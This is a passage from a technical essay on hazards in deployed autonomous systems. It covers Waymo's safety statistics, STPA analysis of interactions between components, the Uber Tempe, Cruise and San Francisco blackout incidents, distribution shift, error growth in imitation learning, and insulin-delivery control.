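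Searches of this kind find failures far more efficiently than random driving. But they don't show how often failures would occur on the road, because the algorithm deliberately departs from the everyday mix of traffic. They also cover only the scenario types that people have specified and the physics they have programmed. The engineers interviewed in *Industry Practices* had to ask whether the critical scenarios they had collected were relevant to their system, and whether they had all of them.

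Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, putting its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles human mistakes, but crashes between human drivers don't include any that only a machine would cause.

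The driverless miles are stronger evidence. Waymo counted 271.3 million of these miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the crashes in its mandatory federal reports, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It weights the human crash data toward the districts where its cars drive most.

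| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These are the company's own calculations, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes of the police-reportable kind were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to judge which minor incidents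 a person would have reported, and it could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

The evidence on injuries is about as good as road safety research gets, and it holds for serious injuries too. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo was lucky, the true expected number could be as high as nine, which is still far below 58.

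Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it does not report them separately. Its total mileage is close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if nobody has died. A single death, whoever was at fault, raises it to about 435 million miles. The RAND benchmark also covers every kind of American road. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it had driven relatively little, and comes from cities without appreciable snow.

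Waymo collected these miles after release, which weakens the record as an answer to the argument about testing. The miles support Waymo's claim that its process for approving releases works well on average, and give it some reason to trust the same process in the next city. But nobody could have used them before release to identify the hazards in the first cars.

A low average also does not rule out a particular hazard. The situation imagined earlier, which occurs once per 10 million miles, would have come up about 27 times in Waymo's record. If one in 50 of these encounters injured somebody, they would be expected to account for about half a crash out of a total of roughly 180.

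## Hazards that come from interactions between components

Some rare situations are dangerous because a car's parts interact badly, even though none of them has broken. When a single part fails, such as a brake line that leaks or a camera that stops working, an engineer can reproduce the fault by testing that part alone under the same conditions. A part that contributes to an interaction hazard can pass the same test, because the danger depends on what other parts are doing at the time. Redundancy also helps less with these hazards, because although a second camera protects against a broken one, a second copy of a correctly working program will send the same harmful command.

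Accidents often combine component failures with unsafe interactions. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the MCAS flight-control software worked as designed but acted on data from a failed sensor. A component can also be weak without having failed, so the line between the two kinds of hazard is a matter of judgment.

### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of accident analysis look for a chain of failures and give each one a probability. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) proposes an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. The people, software and machines in a system form a hierarchy, in which each level sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. Together they must enforce safety constraints, such as a safe stopping distance. An accident occurs when they fail to enforce a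 constraint, which can happen even if every part is working.

Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of what it controls. Many accidents begin when this picture is wrong. Hugues and Cancila cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stayed open after receiving the command to close. The control room monitor showed the command, not the valve's actual position, so the operators made wrong decisions.

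Leveson and John Thomas set out the matching method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Take a car with two automatic functions. Cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and an emergency brake reacts to pedestrians. A third program, the arbiter, decides whose command reaches the brakes and throttle. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury to a pedestrian. The hazard is that the car approaches a pedestrian too fast to stop in time.
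2. Draw the control structure. Both functions send commands to the arbiter, which controls the brakes and throttle. Sensors report speed and distances back to all three programs, and the driver can override them.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Braking is unsafe if it comes too late for a pedestrian, for example, or ends while the pedestrian is still in the lane.
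4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose the emergency brake is slowing the car when the vehicle ahead drives off. Cruise control asks for acceleration to close the gap. If the arbiter obeys the latest command, it releases the brakes.

Each function has done what its designers specified. The analysts can now add a requirement that no acceleration command may override the pedestrian brake, and they can do so from a drawing, before anyone writes the software.

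### Why learned components make this harder

The example is easy because an analyst can read the rules of every part, but a learned part has no exact specification. An analyst can write "the detector misses a pedestrian" in the fourth step, but cannot say in which lighting or from which angle this will happen, or what the detector will report instead. How the rest of the software reacts may depend on that wrong report.

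Retraining adds another difficulty because a learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one input can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) summarizes this as "changing anything changes everything". A change in one model can likewise affect other models that use its output.

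Suppose a detector places pedestrians 30 centimetres closer to the car than they really are, and the developers have tuned the planner to leave one metre of measured clearance. The true gap is 1.3 metres. Retraining then removes the detector's error. The detector scores better in all its own tests, but because the planner has not changed, the car now passes people with 30 centimetres less room.

Components can also interfere with each other through the hardware they share. Hugues and Cancila describe a mobile robot whose navigation software could use so much battery power that the robot cannot finish its task, or so much processor time that other programs miss their deadlines. They add that false alarms from a fault detector can make the system react to faults that do not exist.

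Software agents, in which a language model plans and carries out a task over many steps using outside tools, have a similar problem. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. They conclude that agents often fail because of how the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents interact, so testing the parts and a limited set of their combinations is not enough. They counted and classified the papers without judging the strength of each one's evidence, and they constructed the defects in their case studies themselves. The review makes a good case that this gap in testing exists, but it doesn't estimate how often agents fail this way.

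### Searching for bad combinations

Researchers have measured how many such failures ordinary testing misses in cars. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) worked with the supplier IEE on two versions of a partly self-driving system. Both versions combined cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking, but they used different rules for settling conflicts between these functions. IEE's engineers had written the rules to handle the interactions they knew about.

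The researchers ran models of the system in a physics-based simulator. Their search-based test varied the positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, along with the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. It scored each run on whether it exercised a given rule, whether the system then replaced a function's command with a less safe one (such as weaker braking), and how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement.

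The team counted a run as an interaction failure only if the complete system broke a requirement that the responsible function met when run alone in the same situation. They compared the full score with two simpler ones and repeated each 12-hour search 20 times.

| What guided the search | Failures found, version 1 | Failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercising every rule | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Exercising every rule and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
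| Both of these, plus unsafe overrides | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages per search. All three methods exercised every branch of the conflict rules, so full branch coverage, a common measure of testing, was little evidence that the rules were safe. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random. The engineers agreed that all four came from interactions, said they had not known of them, and identified changes to the rules that would prevent them. The study covers only two versions of one system, in simulation.

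Hazards can also come from interactions between automated cars. Most simulators test one automated car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple model, so those vehicles do not react as another automated car would. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle, but two automated cars with the same starting points and destinations collide as each adjusts to the other.

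The testing tool EVITA searches for scenes with many different interactions and few cars. In tests of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, on a simulated street block in California, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types. DoppelTest, an earlier tool for testing several automated cars together, found 30 of 4 types. EVITA also found more types of collision on simulated highways and suburban roads with a different driving program.

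Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo results fit this conclusion poorly, because there DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found far fewer types of collision. Something other than the variety of interactions must explain part of EVITA's advantage.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was in a supervised trial on public roads, with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failures. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44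 mph, and then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
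| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions before predicting its path. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. So although it tracked the woman until the crash, it never predicted that she would continue walking across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

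At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the woman, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than the software's limit of 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software still could not prevent the crash within its braking limit. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

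The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to rank commands from two systems. Engineers had foreseen that the systems could interfere with each other, but the way they prevented this removed a layer of protection. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

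The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The perception software also never recognised a pedestrian, so Tempe is not a pure interaction hazard, but the misclassification was so dangerous because of how other components responded to it. After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's history when the classification changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, which the delay was meant to prevent.

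### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman in the crosswalk ahead and threw her into the taxi's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi struck the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it drove off, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

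The second movement was a safety routine. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem used the type of collision to determine whether the car should stay put or pull over out of traffic. The subsystem misclassified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

Several other components contributed. The subsystem relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the software was recognising the woman only intermittently and she was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar. Fox Business reported that the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the curb. The remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had already started to move. The trapped woman's body then made a wheel spin, which happened to trigger a separate fault mode that stopped the car. Without that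 fault mode, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term "functional insufficiencies" for weaknesses that involve no such failure, and he finds others earlier in the sequence. The car's software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would not have hit her.

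Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and released an update that made the car stay still in the same situation. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula for rare events, a company would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below that estimate.

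### The San Francisco blackout

An interaction can also involve an entire fleet. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reported that Waymo taxis stopped at unlit traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

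According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm their choice, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was new. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

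The jam may also have made itself worse. Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that some robotaxis were blocking others. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

A small calculation shows how a fleet can jam when each car behaves well. The numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's. Twenty agents serve the fleet, and each answer takes half a minute, so together they can give at most 40 answers a minute. During a blackout, each car drives for 15 minutes on average before it needs an answer, then waits where it is until the answer comes. Once all the agents are constantly busy, the average time from request to answer settles at:

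- R = N/X − Z

Here N is the number of cars, X is the 40 answers a minute, and Z is the 15 minutes of driving between requests.

| Cars in the fleet | Minutes from request to answer | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | usually none |
| 300 | about 0.5 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 1,400 |

During a blackout, the agents can keep up with requests until the fleet reaches about 620 cars. Testing one car in a simulated blackout doesn't reveal this limit, because the car stops for half a minute and then crosses correctly. A trial with 300 cars looks much the same. The limit doesn't show on an ordinary day either. If each car then sends only one request every two hours, even 1,000 cars send about eight a minute, a fifth of what the agents can handle. The hazard can therefore appear just because the fleet grows, even if the cars and the agents' work stay the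 same.

The calculation leaves out cars that block one another, which would lengthen the delays, and cars that resolve the question themselves while waiting, which would shorten them. To fix the problem, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. In the example, this would mean a larger Z. If the cars drove for 30 minutes between requests instead of 15, a fleet of 1,000 would again get its answers in about half a minute.

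### Could STPA have found these hazards?

A defender of STPA could argue that all of these hazards could have been found without an accident. Braking too late is a standard unsafe control action, and the delay in Tempe was a deliberate design choice. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this. For Cruise, asking when it would be dangerous to pull over after a collision leads fairly directly to the case of a person under the car. The blackout was foreseeable too, since Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants.

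This objection is largely right, since all three hazards were foreseeable in kind. But hindsight makes them look easier to find than they were, as it does with MCAS. An analyst working beforehand produces a long list of scenarios, and because STPA does not estimate their probabilities, someone still has to decide which ones justify an expensive redesign. Even after the Cruise crash, according to Koopman, staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They might well have dismissed the same scenario if it had been on a list before the crash.

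STPA is also weaker on details that depend on numbers or learned behaviour. It can lead analysts to ask what happens when a classification changes, but it cannot predict that a detector will switch repeatedly between three labels in under five seconds. The failures in IEE's system also depended on particular speeds, distances and timings, which a simulator can search far more thoroughly than analysts can.

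The result of the analysis also depends on what the analysts include in their drawing. A drawing of one car and one remote agent contains no queue. An analysis of the whole service could include a queue, but its conclusions would hold only for a certain number of cars and agents. In the illustrative blackout, an analysis that correctly found the service safe with 300 cars would be wrong by the time the service had 1,000.

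## Hazards that come from a changing environment

Distribution shift can also make a fleet unsafe, even if the fleet does not grow. It takes several forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### What can change

Here x is an input to a learned component, such as a camera image, and y is the correct output, such as the true distance to an obstacle. The plant's current state is s, the controller's action is a, and the plant's next state is s′.

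- Input shift: P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. An emergency braking system that learned from daylight images has to work at night. The distance to the obstacle doesn't depend on the light, but the network may misjudge it.
- Response shift: P(y | x) changes. If new rules lead makers to build smaller cars, an image in which a car fills a tenth of the frame corresponds to a shorter distance than before.
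- Dynamics shift: P(s′ | s, a) changes. On a wet road, the same braking force at the same speed takes longer to stop the car.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, define input and response shift under their usual names, covariate and concept shift, and use a braking system as their example. Their definitions describe one component's data, so they leave out the plant, but a change in the plant can make a controller fail even when its perception is perfect. In the simulation study *MVAdapt* (2026), a driving policy scored 19 points when the researchers moved it unchanged to other vehicles. A version that also received each vehicle's physical properties scored 78, and it averaged above 60 on vehicles it had not trained on.

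One event often causes several shifts at once. Snow, for example, changes the camera images and lengthens the stopping distance, so retraining the perception network on snowy images would address only the first change.

The hazard also depends on how fast conditions change. A flood or an overnight lane closure is sudden, and the first car may reach it before anyone can warn the fleet. Slow drift, such as tyre wear or a patient's weight gain, leaves plenty of time to react but is easy to overlook, because each day's data look much like the previous day's. The drift is visible only when current data are compared with data from the time of release.

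A deployed system can also change its own environment. If drivers learn that robotaxis always give way, they may start cutting in front of them, and the traffic around robotaxis would then differ from the recorded traffic used to develop them. A small pilot service would be unlikely to reveal this, because few drivers would encounter the cars often enough to learn how they behave.

### How small errors grow in a closed loop

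Distribution shift does more damage in a closed loop, because each error affects the next input. For example, a small steering error puts a car slightly out of position, which changes its view of the road and may make its next decision worse.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if mistakes had no effect on later inputs. The follow-up paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), explains that after one mistake the policy may face situations quite unlike any in the expert's demonstrations.

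In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong, because the expert never strayed and so never demonstrated a recovery. A first mistake at step t then costs about T − t further mistakes, and averaging over all the steps gives roughly T²ε/2. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second:

| Length of drive | Chance of error per step | Expected mistakes if they don't affect inputs | Expected mistakes in the worst case |
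|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 2 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 69 |
| 1 minute | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 149 |

Doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples the worst case. If an outside change such as nightfall raised the error rate tenfold, as in the last row, the policy would spend a quarter of the minute doing the wrong thing.

Ross and Bagnell's result led to a remedy called DAgger. Developers let the learned policy act, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, add these answers to the training data, and train again. The policy thus learns from its own mistakes, and the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is quick, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if one wrong action leads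 to a state from which even the expert cannot recover. DAgger therefore helps least where a single error is irreversible, as with an insulin dose already in the body.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if the expert answers questions during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the errors from plain copying grow only linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses one policy for all time steps and can represent the expert's policy, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

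These guarantees all assume that the policy operates in the same environment as the expert did, so they no longer apply if the environment changes as well.

### Continuous actions

Steering angles and insulin doses vary continuously, which creates a further problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors in operation can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a plant where disturbances die away by themselves. In the problems they construct, the error in operation is at least proportional to:

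- 1.05^H × the error on the expert's own data, up to a ceiling

Here H is the number of steps. The multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result holds for policies that learn only from recordings of the expert, without knowing the plant's dynamics. The policy must also respond smoothly to the current state, and any random noise in its response must have the same distribution in every state.

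A simplified, one-dimensional version of their argument shows where the growth comes from. Let e be a car's distance from its proper path and let each step follow:

- e(t+1) = ±1.05·e(t) + correction

The learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus, and it can't infer the sign from the recordings because an expert who stays exactly on the path keeps e at zero. A correction of −1.05·e removes the error if the sign is plus, but if it is minus, the error more than doubles at every step. Any other correction proportional to e also makes the error grow under at least one of the signs. If the learner makes no correction, an initial error of one centimetre grows to 1.3 metres in 100 steps. The full proof uses more dimensions, so that both candidate plants are stable without any correction. Doing nothing would then be safe but would fail to copy the expert.

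The result by Foster and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the learner matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time. With continuous actions, a learner can come very close but will almost never match exactly. However, their walking robot also had continuous actions and showed no such growth. The 2025 theorem shows that bad cases exist among plants that look harmless, but doesn't estimate how common they are.

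In the accompanying simulation, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell as training went on, while its error in operation rose. A developer who chose among versions by testing them on the held-out data would have picked one of the worst in operation.

Several changes to training avoid the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple copying works if the expert's data include enough small departures from the ideal path to show how the expert corrects them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes adding noise to the expert's actions during recording to produce these departures, and concludes that developers don't need to keep going back to the expert, as DAgger requires. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, also did better than ordinary copying in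 the 2025 simulations.

Another method is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before it uses new sensor data. This helps in a stable plant because errors have time to shrink between decisions. But at ten actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, about as long as the Cruise taxi had between the woman's arrival in its lane and the impact. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in a plant that is unstable without constant correction, errors can double at every step whatever form the policy takes. Developers then need better data or further interaction with the plant or the expert.

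### Driving policies in new places

Researchers often measure the effect of distribution shift by moving a driving policy to another city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it in closed-loop simulation.

| Outcome, % of runs | Policy from Boston | After adaptation to Singapore |
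|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.7 | 7.7 |
| Left the road | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Collided | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5 | 6.5 |

In some runs the vehicle both left the road and collided, so the rows overlap. The adaptation needed no recordings of Singapore's drivers. It removed most of the failures, which suggests that much of the trouble came from the road layout rather than a deeper inability to drive.

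Tests on recordings of the same two cities give much smaller numbers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a different model, SparseDrive, only on Boston data. Its planned paths led to a collision 0.01% of the time in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% of the time in three districts of Singapore. These rates are all low, but the Singapore rates are about ten to fifty times the Boston rate. *RoCA* (2025) reports 0.114% for the same model, near the bottom of the Singapore range. The models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with the closed-loop results.

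Performance varies a great deal even among simulated towns. In *CORAL* (2026), a policy trained in one town reached its destination in at least 68% of runs in each of seven others. Its collision rate ranged from 1% to 25% across the towns, even though there was no other traffic and it could hit only stationary objects.

### Floods and closed lanes

Conditions on public roads can change suddenly. On April 20, 2026, for example, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected the possibly impassable water and drove on at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

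Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from high-speed roads that might flood, but did not change how the driving software responds to water. This was a sensible precaution, but it depends on people or forecasts identifying the risk before a car arrives. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have added little in San Antonio, because the car had detected the water but responded wrongly.

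Freeway roadworks have been harder to handle. A second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated its software in June, and resumed freeway trips on June 25.

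The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and a new recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

These counts show that the June update left a serious hazard in place, but not whether it made such incidents less frequent, since that depends on how many freeway miles the fleet drove in each period. Distribution shift is only part of the explanation. Roadworks are common on freeways, and according to Waymo's July filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. More training images of construction zones might improve recognition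 but would not correct the priorities.

### A changing body

In insulin delivery, the controlled system is the patient's body, and its response to insulin changes from hour to hour. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a person who takes the usual insulin dose for a meal and then exercises hard. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose that is normally right can cause dangerous hypoglycemia.

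The two-equation model of glucose and insulin gives a sense of the size of the effect. With no food arriving and a constant insulin level, glucose settles at:

- G = p₁·G_b / (p₁ + X)

With illustrative values of 0.01 per minute for both p₁ and X, and 220 mg/dL for G_b, glucose settles at 110 mg/dL. If the body becomes twice as sensitive to insulin, X doubles and the same insulin lowers glucose to 73 mg/dL. If sensitivity triples, glucose falls to 55 mg/dL, well below the 70 mg/dL that the safety proof in the earlier example required. The sensor readings can look ordinary for a while after the body has changed.

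Feedback offers some protection against slow changes in insulin sensitivity. If sensitivity rises over several months, the controller receives slightly lower glucose readings each week and reduces the background insulin. It can do much less about exercise straight after a meal, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Slow changes in sensitivity can also make meal doses wrong if the pump calculates them from a fixed ratio of insulin to carbohydrate that nobody has updated.

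The evidence from actual use is less precise than the evidence on driving. Ngabonziza and colleagues cite several post-release studies, including their own analysis, in which users spent significant time with high glucose after meals, and more when they ate more. They suspect the cause is patterns of use that pre-release tests did not include. They give no figures on how performance changes over months, and late or inaccurate meal entries could produce the same high glucose without any change in the body.

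### Harmless and harmful shift

A shift is harmful if it leads the closed loop into a hazardous state it would otherwise have avoided. Many shifts are harmless, and how much the new data differ from the old is a poor guide to which ones are harmful.

Robot experiments show this clearly because researchers can change one thing at a time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took a set of simulated tasks for robot arms and varied seven conditions, including the lighting, the background and the camera's position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a new model, with these results:

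| What changed | Loss in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.5 |
| Background | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 1.6 |
| Camera position | 78.8 |

Changing the background hardly affected the model's success rate, even though it can alter most of the pixels in an image. Moving the camera reduced the success rate to 9.8%, although a person would still recognise the scene at once. The model had learned to connect each part of the image with a place to reach for, and moving the camera put the same object in a different part of the image. On a car, a knock that tilts a camera bracket could have a similar effect.

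A model can also perform well under a shift because of a flaw. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions had little effect on the models they tested, and further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely.

A system that fails at its task more often in a new environment does not necessarily cause more harm. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three driving policies in simulated towns they had not trained in. The paper's new policy completed only 5.8% of its trips, the lowest share, compared with 14.3% for the best policy. But it also had the lowest average collision speed, at 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for each of the other two. Someone choosing a policy for use near pedestrians might reasonably prefer it despite its lower completion rate.

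Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that an alarm that reacts to unfamiliar data can flag shifts the system could have handled, causing it to stop or hand over control needlessly. People who get too many false alarms also learn to ignore the real ones. Lin and Lee prefer to monitor whether the system is about to violate a safety requirement.

### Does broad training make shift a shrinking problem?

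Many developers expect shift to matter less as training data grow. A foundation model is trained on a very large and varied collection of text, images or recordings before any specialised training. That collection already includes night, snow and most kinds of vehicle, so conditions that were rare in a small network's training data may be common in the foundation model's. The tiny performance losses from changes in lighting and background support this view, as does Waymo's low rate of injury crashes across several cities.

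The robot results from 2025 and 2026 support only part of this claim. Fei and colleagues tested several leading models that build on such broad training. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with the largest drops when the camera's position or the robot's starting position changed. Newer methods have recovered some of the loss. In *One View, One Action* (2026), average success after a camera move rose from 26.7% with an earlier model to 60.0%, and after a change in the robot's starting position from 30.0% to 56.7%. These figures are rough because the researchers ran only five attempts for each task and configuration, but the improvement is large.

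These robots had broad training but learned their final task from a single fixed camera, and that narrow last step may explain their results. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested this by training on several camera positions and then using a new one. With an improved method, a real robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 at placing headphones on a stand. With ordinary training on the same mix of views, it placed the headphones in 5 of 30 attempts. The headphone task needs fine alignment, and the robot had trouble judging depth from an unfamiliar angle. More varied training data helped but could not make up for information missing from the new view.

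Distribution shift is becoming a smaller problem for changes in appearance and, more slowly, for changes in geometry. Broad image data help less with changes in the physical system being controlled, since a photograph of a wet road doesn't show how a particular car will brake on it. The remaining shifts will also be harder to find before release, because it takes more test miles to encounter dangerous situations as they become rarer.

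## Hazards that come from how people use and supervise the system

People also change their behaviour as they use a system. Someone who has used steering assistance for a month drives differently from someone who collected the car yesterday, even on the same road in the same weather. Maity and colleagues argue that people act in response to what they have seen the system do, both recently and over the long term. They therefore object to modelling user actions as a random disturbance, much like sensor noise, as designers often do. In closed-loop notation, the human input p(t) depends on the whole history of readings, actions and alarms up to time t.

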